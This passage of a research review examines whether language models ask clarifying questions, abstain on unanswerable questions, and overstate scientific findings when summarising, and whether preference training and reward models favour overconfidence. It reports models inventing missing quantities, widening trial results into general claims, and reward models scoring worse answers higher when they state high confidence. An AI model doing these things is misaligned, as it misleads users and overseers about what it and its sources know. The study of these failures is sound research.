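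The models were also old when the paper appeared in May 2026. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 from 2023. The text names Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, but an appendix table lists the 4.5 versions of both, so it is unclear which Claude models produced the results.

### Whether the models recognise ambiguity

Su and Cardie describe their result as "knowing but not showing". The evidence for knowing is that eight of the ten models, when asked to judge, called roughly 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions ambiguous. However, a model that called every question ambiguous would score 100% on this measure. Balanced accuracy is fairer because it averages the share of ambiguous questions that the model calls ambiguous and the share of clear questions that it calls clear. Guessing at random or always giving the same verdict would score 50%. The table shows the results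 without passages, with balanced accuracy calculated from Su and Cardie's figures.

| Model | Ambiguous questions called ambiguous | Clear questions called ambiguous | Balanced accuracy | Ambiguous questions on which it asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 62.2% | 2.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 61.9% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 61.2% | 41.4% | 59.9% | 0.7% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 59.2% | 0.5% |
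| GPT-4o mini | 60.3% | 49.2% | 55.6% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 54.6% | 0.5% |
| Claude Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 53.6% | 4.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65.2% | 60.5% | 52.4% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.0% | 63.3% | 52.4% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 50.8% | 1.9% |

The best model scores 12 points above chance, and Qwen2.5-14B barely beats it. When the models are given passages, scores range from 51.3% to 67.2%. The average rises from 56% to 60%, mainly because most models then call fewer clear questions ambiguous.

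These figures may be somewhat unfair to the models. AmbigQA treats a question as clear if it has one interpretation given the retrieved passages, so a model without the passages could name a legitimate second reading and be marked wrong. The judging prompt also counts any question that could refer to different periods or contexts as ambiguous, which includes most short factual questions. But this broad definition raises both the share of ambiguous questions that models recognise and the share of clear questions they wrongly call ambiguous. GPT-4.1 still called 52% of the rewritten questions ambiguous.

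If GPT-4.1 had asked for clarification whenever it judged a question ambiguous, it would have done so for 434 ambiguous questions and 220 clear ones out of the 1,000, so a third of its requests would have been unnecessary. Such unreliable judgments are a plausible reason for not asking, whatever the training rewarded. GPT-4's failure to ask is even easier to explain, since it recognised only 15% of the ambiguous questions.

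Earlier results on whether models recognise ambiguity were worse. For *CLAMBER*, Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2024) collected about 12,000 queries, such as "Tell me about the source of Nile", which could refer to the river or to a board game of that name. They tested ChatGPT and several smaller open models, all now outdated. Asking the models to reason step by step or showing them worked examples improved their recognition of ambiguity only marginally, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that these techniques made the smaller models overconfident. Models that did recognise an ambiguous query often failed to work out what to ask about it. Su and Cardie's figures suggest modest progress since then, from 52% balanced accuracy for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model Zhang and colleagues tested as ChatGPT, to 62% for GPT-4.1.

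### Abstention and reasoning models

Asking is only one way to avoid sounding falsely certain. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) counts a reply as an abstention if it asks for clarification, admits ignorance, adds a caveat about the uncertainty or answers only part of the question. The benchmark combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer. Some questions concern things nobody knows, rest on a false premise, depend on personal opinion or have answers that may have changed since training. Others are underspecified in the sense used here. For example, an owner might ask how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram without mentioning the dog's weight.

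The main measure was recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which a model abstained. It ranged from nearly perfect on a set of well-known unknowns to nearly zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. Model size made almost no difference, as Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters abstained about as well as the version with 8 billion. A small Llama model labeled the responses, and it agreed with human labels on 88% of a checked sample.

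Kirichenko and colleagues then tested two reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. They compared each one with the ordinary model it was trained from, so both models in a pair had the same architecture and pretraining. Abstention fell by 24% on average after the reasoning training. It fell even in mathematics, where the team had deleted everything before the final question from ordinary word problems. The reasoning models often made up the missing quantities and used them to give an answer.

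Letting a model reason for longer didn't generally help it abstain. As the reasoning limit rose from 512 to 4,096 tokens, one of the two models, s1.1, solved more of the answerable problems, but it abstained on the unanswerable ones about as often as before in one dataset and less often in another. OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results when the researchers varied its reasoning effort.

The models' reasoning often contained doubts that their final answers left out. Similarly, *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) concludes that reasoning models register whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't. This is better evidence than Su and Cardie's that models can detect a flaw in a question without saying so, because the doubt and the confident answer come from the same attempt at the same question. But the evidence has a weakness. When Kirichenko and colleagues counted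 doubts in the reasoning as abstentions, the models also "abstained" on more questions that did have an answer. The developers of s1.1 had trained it to interrupt itself with "Wait" and criticise its own work, so it expresses doubt whether or not anything is missing.

Both ordinary and reasoning models abstained more often when a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's request) described when to abstain, and needless abstentions did not rise significantly. At least part of their tendency to answer instead of abstaining is therefore a default that a few sentences of instruction can change.

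In August 2026, researchers changed 500 multiple-choice questions from MedMCQA, a collection of medical exam questions. In one version they added wording that made the clinical picture sound uncertain, and in another they removed the correct option, so that the model should abstain. Accuracy fell as uncertainty rose, but the models' confidence didn't fall to match, so they made more confident errors. When the correct option was missing, some models regularly abstained and others kept choosing a wrong one. The exam format complicates the abstention result, because a list of options implies that one of them is right. The version with added wording tests sensitivity to cautious language, which doesn't necessarily give a question more than one meaning.

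### Search agents that can ask

Newer models did better when asking was a listed option. In *When Search Agents Should Ask*, Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on DiscoBench. This benchmark has 211 tasks, written mainly in Chinese, that each require a chain of web searches. At every step the agent can search, ask or answer. If it asks a relevant question, another model playing the user supplies a clue.

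The researchers wrote each task to have a single answer, then removed or altered details. For example, one task described a game by the studio Pathea that had won the bronze prize at the GWB Indie Game Awards. The researchers changed this to a game that "won an award", which is true of both *My Time at Portia* and *My Time at Sandrock*. An agent that chooses *Portia* still finds a publisher for the next step, so it gets no sign of the mistake and spends the rest of its search on the wrong game.

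Without any warning about ambiguity, the best model, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, completed 43.1% of the tasks and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 39.8%. Tao and colleagues also gave five of the models unambiguous questions, and the models' accuracy was 27 to 40 percentage points higher. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, scored 40.8% on the ambiguous questions and 81.0% on the unambiguous ones.

Nine of the models reached the same 146 ambiguous steps, so how often they asked can be compared directly. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked at about 60% of these steps, Doubao at 49% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 32%. Kimi-K2.6 and Hunyuan-3.0-Preview asked least, at 23%. Even 23% is several times the highest rate that Su and Cardie found. The difference may arise because the models are newer, because the harness offers asking as one of three moves, or because a search that returns two candidates makes an ambiguity visible. The experiment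 doesn't separate these explanations.

Agents almost always searched at least once, which is a form of verification, before asking a question. When an agent searched and then asked, the step succeeded 93% of the time on average, compared with 57% when it guessed after three searches or fewer and 52% when it guessed after more than three. Tao and colleagues take repeated searching as a sign that an agent has noticed several candidates but fails to ask which is right. That may be so, but agents probably also search longest at the hardest steps, which would lower the success rate anyway. The advantage of asking also depends on the simulated user, whose prepared clue always points to the right candidate. Guessing between two equally plausible candidates would succeed half the time, close to what the guessing agents achieved.

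When the prompt warned about ambiguity and told the agents to ask if necessary, the ten models with usable results asked more often. Their average score for detecting ambiguity, on a scale that penalises both missed ambiguities and needless questions, rose from 45% to 65%. The share of completed tasks rose only from 28.6% to 33.7%, and Claude Opus 4.7's share fell by a point. One wrong choice at any step can still make the final answer wrong.

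The researchers made 27% of the altered steps factually wrong rather than ambiguous, for example by inventing a nickname for the Netherlands. Models detected these errors more easily than descriptions that fit several things, probably because a search for something that doesn't exist finds nothing. An agent that finds a plausible *Portia* has no similar reason to stop.

When Tao and colleagues raised Doubao's reasoning effort from medium to high, the share of ambiguous steps it caught rose from 37% to 47%. In AbstentionBench, by contrast, allowing more reasoning had generally made abstention worse. One possible reason for the difference is that a search agent can use the extra effort to compare candidates it has found, while a model working on a word problem can't recover a deleted number by reasoning longer.

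The newest models in these experiments date from early 2026, so the results may not hold for models released since mid-2026. Anthropic intended Claude Opus 4.8 to flag uncertainty more often than its predecessors, according to The Decoder's *AI search agents don't fail at searching*, but Tao and colleagues tested only version 4.7.

### Does confidence fall as ambiguity rises?

A 2025 study by Trent Cash and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University measured confidence directly, which counting questions and abstentions does not do. People and four language models estimated numerically how well they would do at tasks such as answering trivia questions and identifying hand-drawn pictures, then did the tasks and estimated how well they had done. Both groups tended to be overconfident beforehand. Afterwards, people lowered their estimates towards their real scores, while the models, if anything,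 raised theirs. *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, Bittel's account of the study for the university, gives the most extreme case: Gemini predicted that it would identify 10 of 20 drawings, identified fewer than one on average, and then estimated that it had got 14 right.

The models weren't overconfident on every task. *Quantifying Uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and Christie, 2024), an early poster from the same project, reports that ChatGPT's average confidence in its predictions of American football results was close to its accuracy, while people were slightly underconfident. Neither people nor models were much good at giving higher confidence to the predictions that turned out right. None of these tasks varied how many meanings a question could have, so they measure uncertainty about the answer, not about what the asker meant.

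In *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty*, Ali, Sieker and colleagues (2026) came closer to varying ambiguity itself. They showed models three small grids of colored squares and a person's description of one of them, such as "Middle square is dark purple". In the easy condition, the other two grids looked quite different from the one described. In the hard condition, all three were similar, so the same kind of description singled out its target less clearly. They had each model choose a grid five times and measured its confidence as the share of choices that agreed. In a separate run, they told the model to ask for clarification when uncertain.

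| Model | Accuracy, easy to hard | Agreement, easy to hard | Asked, easy to hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 98% to 87% | 100% to 97% | 6% to 17% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 86% to 68% | 93% to 90% | 26% to 24% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 56% to 52% | 89% to 87% | 0% to 0% |

Confidence fell by two or three points in every model, while accuracy fell by 11 points in GPT-5-mini and 18 in the larger Qwen model. A reward that narrows a model's answers to one reading would produce this high agreement, but so would other causes. People's confidence also tends to fall too little as tasks get harder, so a similar pattern can occur without reward-model training.

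The last column is more encouraging for GPT-5-mini, which asked nearly three times as often in the hard condition. It also tended to ask about items it was more likely to get wrong. Without the option of asking, it had answered 71% of those items correctly, compared with 91% overall. The larger Qwen model asked about a quarter of the time regardless of difficulty. A researcher answered all 116 of its questions and judged only 42% of them relevant to the task. With those answers, the model's accuracy on the same items fell slightly, from 78% to 74%, while its confidence rose from 87% to 90%.

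Similarity between grids is only a rough proxy for ambiguity, since a model may fail because it distinguishes the colors poorly. The study also measured only agreement between samples, not stated confidence or wording. A more direct experiment would compare stated confidence and hedges across pairs of questions like those in AmbigQA, with one question ambiguous and the other rewritten to allow only one reading. Neither Cash and colleagues nor Ali and colleagues ran that comparison.

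### What people do

People often leave ambiguity unresolved too, so a model that doesn't ask a clarifying question is not necessarily failing. Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025), in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, studied 100 conversations from a building game set in a Minecraft-like world. One player can see the target structure and gives instructions, and the other places the blocks. The researchers identified phrases that could refer to more than one thing, such as "the red end" of a row with red at both ends. In the 16 cases that concerned objects in the game, the human builders never asked which object the instructor meant. Language models in the same position asked a relevant question in zero to five of these cases, depending on the model and prompt.

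The builders were generally willing to ask questions. They often asked about details the instructor had left out, such as the color of a block. They also often placed the blocks first and then asked "like that?", which is sensible when a misplaced block takes a second to remove. In one conversation a builder misread "the previous one" and had to redo the work, but lost little by it. Under the earlier decision rule, the loss from a mistake was so small that even a brief question was hardly worthwhile. In ordinary conversation, however, people stop to sort out misunderstandings once every 84 seconds on average, according to research across several languages that Ali and colleagues cite.

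Madge and colleagues also report that reasoning models, and older models told to think step by step, asked more questions than an older model without such help. The evidence for this apparent contradiction of AbstentionBench is weak. The prompt told the models that they must include a question if an instruction was potentially unclear, but nobody told the human builders to do this. And the model that asked the most relevant questions was Llama 3.3 70B, which Madge and colleagues group with the reasoning models. Kirichenko and colleagues used the same model as their non-reasoning baseline, and found that it abstained less after reasoning training. Without Llama 3.3, the best result for a reasoning model is three relevant questions out of 16, the same as for an older model with a worked example in its prompt.

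### Why these results don't identify a cause

Models in these experiments answer far more often than they ask, though an instruction or an explicit option to ask changes how often they do each. Raters' preferences, accuracy grading and a lack of questions among the supervised examples could each explain why models answer so often. Pretraining alone might also explain it, since the training text includes many cases where people reply to vague questions without asking what they mean. Su and Cardie, and Tao and colleagues, tested only finished models, so their results don't show which explanation is right.

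Kirichenko and colleagues' pairs of models are more informative because they differ only in their later training. The comparisons suggest that reasoning training reduces abstention, and the researchers suspect the cause is a reward that favours definite answers. But both reasoning models learned by imitating worked solutions written by a stronger model, and were not themselves rewarded for correct answers. If a reward is responsible, its effect must have reached them through those solutions.

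The same researchers also tested Tülu 3, a series of models whose developers released a version after each stage of training. Abstention generally rose during the supervised stage and again during preference training, the opposite of what one would expect if preference training discouraged the model from expressing doubt. But on questions that lacked necessary context, abstention dropped sharply during the supervised stage, before any preference training. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the training examples contained too few such questions. The final stage, which rewarded answers that passed an automatic check, lowered abstention again.

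## Summaries that claim more than their sources

When a model answers only one reading of an ambiguous question, it is often unclear whether it had the information to recognize the other. Summaries remove much of that doubt because the source is in the prompt. If a summary claims more than its source, the model wrote a broader claim even though the narrower one was in its input.

Suppose a paper reports that "the drug reduced events in this trial's patients", and a chatbot summarises this as "the drug reduces events". The summary omits the restriction to the trial's patients, who might be 600 diabetics over the age of 65. It also changes the tense from past to present, which turns a result from one trial into a claim about what the drug does in general. And it has no quantifier, such as "some" or "most", to limit how many patients the claim covers.

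Linguists call an unquantified statement like the second one a generic. It could mean that the drug helps some patients, most of them or all of them. The summary is therefore ambiguous itself, and a healthy 45-year-old has no reason to think that it doesn't apply to her. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) report in *Generics in science communication* that undergraduates in earlier experiments took generics to cover almost every member of a category.

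### Ten models and 4,900 summaries

The main evidence comes from *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025). Peters and Chin-Yee collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, 4,300 of abstracts and 600 of full medical articles. They took half of their 200 abstracts from four leading medical journals and half from *Science*, *Nature* and two behavioural science journals.

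Two coders classed a text's conclusions as "generalised" if they included a generic ("parental warmth is protective"), a result in the present tense, or a recommendation ("CBT should be recommended for OCD patients"). A third researcher, who didn't know where each text came from, recoded 100 of the texts. Agreement, corrected for chance, was high (kappa between 0.79 and 0.95). The coders judged only whether a text made a broad claim, not whether the claim was justified.

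Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 had generalised conclusions. The table shows how many percentage points higher that share was among each model's summaries of the 100 abstracts. The models received a plain request for a summary, a request to work step by step, or a request not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Model | Plain | Step by step | No inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14 | 17 | 26 |
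| GPT-4 Turbo | 30 | 30 | 36 |
| Llama 2 70B | 31 | not tested | not tested |
| Claude 2 | −1 | not tested | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 55 | 60 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 21 | not tested | not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69 | 56 | 73 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 19 | 4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20 | not tested | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 48 | 67 |

The study's best-known result is that the worst models, ChatGPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek, overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. These figures are increases over the 20% of abstracts that already had broad conclusions. The other 80 abstracts had restricted conclusions, and Llama 3.3 widened 73 of them when told to avoid inaccuracies. One of these abstracts concluded that two weekly doses of dulaglutide had controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama called the drug "an effective and safe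 treatment option" for such patients, leaving out the doses, the placebo and the 26 weeks.

Newer models generally did worse than older ones, except for ChatGPT-4.5 and the Claude models. Peters and Chin-Yee count six of the ten models as producing summaries significantly more general than the abstracts, including ChatGPT-4.5 but not Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The results for those two differ only slightly, with p-values of 0.047 and 0.064, and neither meets the stricter threshold of 0.025 that the researchers had set for this analysis.

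Asking for accuracy roughly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion across the models, compared with the plain request (odds ratio 1.90, 95% interval 1.11 to 3.26), although Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest the effect is similar to how people who try not to think of a pink elephant end up thinking of one, but they didn't test this. The instruction also didn't cover scope, so a model could get every number right and still generalise a finding by changing "was" to "is".

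Temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, had a larger effect. At a temperature of 0, the odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7. Most chatbot users can't change this setting.

To compare the models with human writers, Peters and Chin-Yee used 100 medical articles that experts had already summarised for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for clinicians. The experts' summaries were not significantly more general than the articles. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts' (95% interval 3.06 to 7.70). Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* describes this as "nearly five times as likely", but odds are not probabilities. If 30% of the experts' summaries had been generalised (an invented figure), an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that 68% of the models' were,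 a little over twice as many. The ratio also varied widely between models, from about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo to 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek.

### How people and models read generics

Whether this widening misleads readers depends on how they interpret it. Peters and colleagues gave 18 research conclusions from psychology and medicine to 192 laypeople (people with at most an undergraduate degree) and 240 people with higher degrees. They also collected 50 sets of ratings each from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Each conclusion appeared as a generic ("statins reduce the risk"), in the past tense, or with a hedge such as "might" or "the study suggests". Participants rated on five-point scales how widely the conclusion applied, how credible it was and how likely they were to do something with it.

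Across all groups, conclusions in the past tense scored 0.36 points lower for breadth than generics, and hedged ones scored 0.30 points lower. Psychologists and biomedical researchers rated the generics 0.32 and 0.48 points narrower than laypeople did. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek rated them 0.25 and 0.53 points broader than laypeople did, and also rated them more credible. A scientist may therefore write a generic expecting colleagues to infer its limits, and a model may then interpret it more broadly than even a layperson would.

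The researchers also asked which wording best reports a statistically significant finding of medium size. Of the people who chose one, 64% preferred "this study suggests" and only 6% preferred the bare generic. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek both rated generics highly, but ChatGPT-5 chose the generic 52% of the time and DeepSeek only 4%, so a model's ratings don't reliably predict which wording it will choose. Some of the high ratings may also have been justified. DeepSeek often cited related findings, and the claim about statins, for example, is supported by far more than one study.

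### What the coding counts as an error

Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, objects that Peters and Chin-Yee measure faithfulness to a text's wording rather than distortion of the evidence. Abstracts in elite medical journals are among the most cautious passages scientists write, and authors generalise much more freely in their discussion sections. Readers expect a summary to do some interpretation, and a summary also has to leave things out. On this view, part of the measured error comes from comparing two different kinds of writing.

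The comparison with *NEJM Journal Watch* only partly answers this objection. Its writers also had to shorten a whole article, and they didn't significantly widen its conclusions. But they are experts writing for doctors, and a university press office might have generalised as much as the models did. Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge this, and they answer the broader point by arguing that someone who asks only for a summary has not asked for claims that go beyond the text.

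The coding also depends heavily on tense. In Peters and Chin-Yee's breakdown for the four older models, the number of overgeneralised summaries under every prompt equals the number that changed from past to present tense. For those models, at least, the main measure amounts to a count of tense changes. The evidence on whether tense matters to lay readers is mixed. Tense affected breadth ratings in the follow-up, but *Generic Language in the Communication of Health Research* (2025) found that readers considered generic headlines no more generalisable than past-tense ones, and only slightly more so than headlines with the word "some". Some of the counted errors may therefore make little difference to what readers believe, while omitting a dose or an age group could matter a great deal.

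The increase in generalised conclusions also came largely from summaries of medical abstracts, in a field where journals favour the past tense. Of the 200 original abstracts, 108 had generalised conclusions, including 88 of the 100 non-medical ones. With the plain request, the four older models produced between 83 and 91 generalised summaries of those 100, so there was almost no overall increase outside medicine. The models may still have overstated the non-medical findings, because the coding can't register a broad conclusion becoming broader.

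### Newer models and attempted fixes

Peters and Chin-Yee last collected summaries in March 2025, and nobody appears to have repeated their full test on models from 2026. Grawitch used their three prompts to summarise Peters and Chin-Yee's own article with ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the same generalisations didn't reliably appear. He describes this result as only an anecdote because he tested one article.

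*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest larger test, though it measured certainty instead of scope. A claim can be hedged but apply to everyone ("the drug may reduce events"), or be certain but narrow ("the drug definitely reduced events in this trial"). Models paraphrased 397 scientific findings or rewrote them as newspaper reports, and paraphrased 800 sentences from radiology reports or simplified them for patients. Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, judged which version of each sentence sounded more certain. On a sample of 240 pairs, it agreed with the average human judgment better than individual people typically did, though people didn't agree with each other much.

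Most of the five models in the main test raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. Belem and colleagues then tested larger models on two of the tasks. The table gives the percentage of sentences that became more or less certain, with the figures for less certain sentences calculated from the published totals.

| Model | News, more certain | News, less certain | Radiology paraphrase, more certain | Radiology paraphrase, less certain |
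|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1 | 31.0 | 16.2 | 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7 | 24.0 | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9 | 19.6 | 15.5 | 3.1 |

All three made radiology findings sound more certain more often than they made them sound less certain. In news writing, however, GPT-5.4 lowered certainty twice as often as it raised it, which doesn't fit the general bias towards certainty that Belem and colleagues describe. The changes can also accumulate. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased radiology sentences and then repeatedly paraphrased its own output, the share of sentences that were more certain than the original rose from 20% after one round to 40% after five.

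A temperature of 0 increased the distortion here by 9% to 20%, mostly towards greater certainty, yet Peters and Chin-Yee recommend that setting as a remedy. The studies used different models and measured different things, so both results may be right, but a low temperature isn't a dependable fix.

Instructions worked better when they named the property to preserve. When told to keep the meaning and not to hallucinate, the models still increased certainty more often than they decreased it. Adding an instruction to preserve certainty made increases and decreases roughly equally common, but the models still changed the certainty of about 40% of the scientific findings they rewrote. Peters and Chin-Yee propose that developers enforce the past tense, but they didn't test the idea. In their follow-up, laypeople read even past-tense conclusions much more broadly than researchers in the field did,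 which is a reason to doubt the proposal. Stating explicitly who was studied ("in 600 diabetics over 65") is probably safer.

Asking specific questions may also help. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), researchers asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro about papers on microbes and cancer and found no hallucinations or distortions in 75 answers from each. The smaller GPT-5 Nano had seven. A question about a study's method leaves less room for a sweeping conclusion than a request for a summary, though the researchers didn't check the answers for tense or generic statements.

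### Is helpfulness training the cause?

Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that helpfulness training contributes to overgeneralisation. Human raters may prefer answers that sound confident and widely applicable, so a model trained on their choices would learn to leave out limits. As evidence, they note that ChatGPT-4.5, then still a "research preview", overgeneralised less than most of the other new models. This is weak evidence because a preview release can already have been through preference training, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a finished product, did about equally well. Developers train all of these chatbots to be helpful, yet with the plain request the increase among the newer models ranged from 11 to 69 points, so helpfulness training in general can't explain the range, although differences in how each company does it might.

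In the follow-up, ChatGPT-5 often justified the generic as confident, direct and "easiest for non-expert audiences to interpret and use". These explanations fit the suggestion better, since a rater looking for helpfulness might reward roughly those qualities. But a model's explanation of its choice is not evidence of which training stage produced that choice.

The style of published science is a serious competing explanation. *How scientists communicate* (DeJesus, Callanan and Gelman, 2020) found that generics were widespread in psychology articles and that readers judged them more important than specific statements. A model could learn this style in pretraining and apply it when summarising a medical abstract that avoids it. Peters's partial objection, reported by Utrecht University, is that many of the source texts had no such generalisations and the summaries added them. In those cases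 the model can't simply have copied them from the source, but it could still have learned the habit from millions of other texts. Outside medicine, 88 of the 100 abstracts were generalised, which shows how common the style is even in leading journals.

Conventions for stating claims also differ between fields. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026), a language model rated claims as weakest in the humanities and social sciences and strongest in the formal sciences. Future training text may contain even fewer hedges, since *SciZoom* (2026) found that hedges in machine-learning abstracts fell by 22.8% after language models came into use. This drop is consistent with models removing hedges from researchers' drafts.

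Pressure for brevity explains less of the overclaiming. Leaving out "in this trial's patients" and changing "reduced" to "reduces" both broaden a claim, but only the first saves words. Belem and colleagues found that differences in length didn't fully account for the added certainty. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries with those of five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models shortened their sources less than the human writers did, yet raters found the human summaries more faithful. The raters also ranked the human summary above any given model's at least 66% of the time, so people don't always prefer the less faithful text. But they had scored faithfulness separately, which someone choosing quickly between two chatbot replies may not do.

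Belem and colleagues also tested whether models strengthen claims they already support, and found no meaningful correlation. They list preference training as another hypothesis but say their experiments don't establish it. Earlier work they cite found a preference for confident wording after RLHF, but in question answering rather than rewriting. A direct test would compare summaries of the same abstracts by versions of one model saved before and after preference training. Tülu 3, which Kirichenko and colleagues used to study abstention, would make it possible, but neither Peters and Chin-Yee nor Belem and colleagues ran this test.

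## Comparing models before and after helpfulness training

Researchers have compared the same models before and after preference training, though on question answering and conversation instead of summaries. They have also examined raters' choices and the reward models fitted to those choices. If raters cause models to sound too sure, there should be some sign of it in the choices, the reward models' scores and the trained models.

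### What raters chose

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) looked for hedges and emphatic phrases in four public datasets of paired responses, including data from OpenAI and Anthropic. Hedges such as "I'm not sure" appeared in 5.02% of the responses that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Emphatic phrases such as "I am certain" appeared in 2.95% of the rejected responses and 2.72% of the chosen ones.

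Both differences are statistically significant but very small. Among a thousand pairs, about 50 of the rejected responses and 45 of the chosen ones would contain a hedge, so a response with a hedge was chosen about 47% of the time. A response with an emphatic phrase was chosen about 48% of the time. Raters did not favour emphatic certainty, and Zhou and colleagues conclude that they were biased against doubt rather than in favour of certainty.

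Direct comparisons support this conclusion, but their results are not fully consistent. Raters chose hedged responses 8% less often than emphatic ones and 9% less often than plain ones, which contain neither kind of phrase. They also chose plain responses 9% more often than emphatic ones. If these figures reflected a single scale of preference, raters should have favored plain responses over hedged ones by about 17%, rather than 9%. The pairs probably differed in other ways that affected the choice.

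Hedged and emphatic answers likely differ in accuracy. When Zhou and colleagues gave nine chat models multiple-choice questions, 32% of the hedged answers and 53% of the emphatic ones were correct. If the responses in the preference data followed a similar pattern, raters who cared only about correctness would also have rejected more of the hedged ones. To test whether raters dislike hedging itself, researchers would have to show them the same answer with and without the hedge.

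Training could amplify even a preference this slight. If a reward model reproduced it exactly and the penalty for drifting were weak ($\beta = 0.1$), the odds of a hedge would fall by about two-thirds under the amplification formula.

### What reward models score

Researchers can test a reward model by changing a few words in a response and comparing the scores. Zhou and colleagues did this with an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project, trained on the same preference datasets. They gave it questions of the form "What is the capital of X?", each paired with the opening of a reply, such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86.

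By the Bradley-Terry formula, these scores mean that plain wording would beat hedged wording in 99.7% of comparisons, and emphatic wording would beat hedged wording in about 94%. The raters' choices were much less lopsided. The probe may be partly responsible, because "I'm not sure, maybe it's" is a poor reply when no answer follows, and the reward model had probably seen few such fragments. The order of the three scores is therefore better evidence than the distances between them, and all three come from a single reward model.

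Leng and colleagues tested several reward models on complete responses from RewardBench, a collection of response pairs that records which response is better. They added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to the end of each response, with the number drawn at random from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low. When two copies of a response differed only in this line, the reward models tended to score the high-confidence copy higher, even if the response was the worse one in its pair. When the worse response had a high number and the better one a low number, the reward models scored the worse response above the better one much more often than without the numbers.

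Every reward model they tested had this bias, to varying degrees. The bias weakened but remained when they removed an instruction asking for a confidence rating.

It is reasonable for a good response to score higher when it states high confidence, but bad responses did too. It is unclear how much of this bias comes from raters. Leng and colleagues note that the datasets for training reward models generally contain no explicit confidence ratings, so raters can't have taught the preference directly, though it might extend from their reaction to hedges. Part of the bias could also come from pretraining, because developers usually build a reward model from a language model, and in ordinary text a score of nine out of ten tends to accompany something good.

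### Stated confidence and two corrected rewards

The bias in reward models' scores matters only if training passes it on to the language model. Leng and colleagues first compared public versions of Llama 3 8B before and after RLHF, and of Tulu 2 7B before and after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of chosen and rejected responses without a separate reward model. When asked to rate their confidence from 0 to 10, the earlier, supervised versions gave a fairly wide range of ratings, while the preference-trained versions mostly gave ratings near the top of the scale.

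They then trained models themselves, starting from supervised versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm commonly used for the reinforcement learning stage, and tried two ways of correcting the reward.

The PPO-M method changes the reward model. It adds random high and low confidence ratings to responses from preference datasets, then trains the reward model further on those responses. The reward model learns to score a chosen response higher when its confidence rating is high, and a rejected response higher when its rating is low.

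PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores. It removes the confidence rating from the response, scores the rest as $\hat r$ and compares this with a running average of recent scores, $\bar r$. The final reward is

$$r = \hat r + 2\,(\hat r - \bar r)\,(s - 0.5)$$

where $s$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose that a response scores one point above average. The model gains another point if it stated a confidence of 10 out of 10, and loses 0.6 points if it stated 2. If the response scores one point below average, the model loses a point for stating 10 and gains 0.6 for stating 2.

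Neither method needs an answer key, so both can be used for open-ended requests. However, they tie confidence to the reward model's score for a response, which doesn't always reflect whether the response is true.

The table gives the expected calibration error of Llama 3 8B's stated confidence when the model answered without showing any working. The "PPO with ratings" column is a control, for which Leng and colleagues asked for confidence ratings during training, as they did for the two corrected versions, but did not correct the reward.

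| Test | Supervised only | Ordinary PPO | PPO with ratings | PPO-M | PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.895 | 0.839 | 0.803 |
| Science exams (SciQ) | 0.093 | 0.068 | 0.096 | 0.027 | 0.032 |
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 0.208 | 0.173 | 0.222 | 0.121 | 0.046 |
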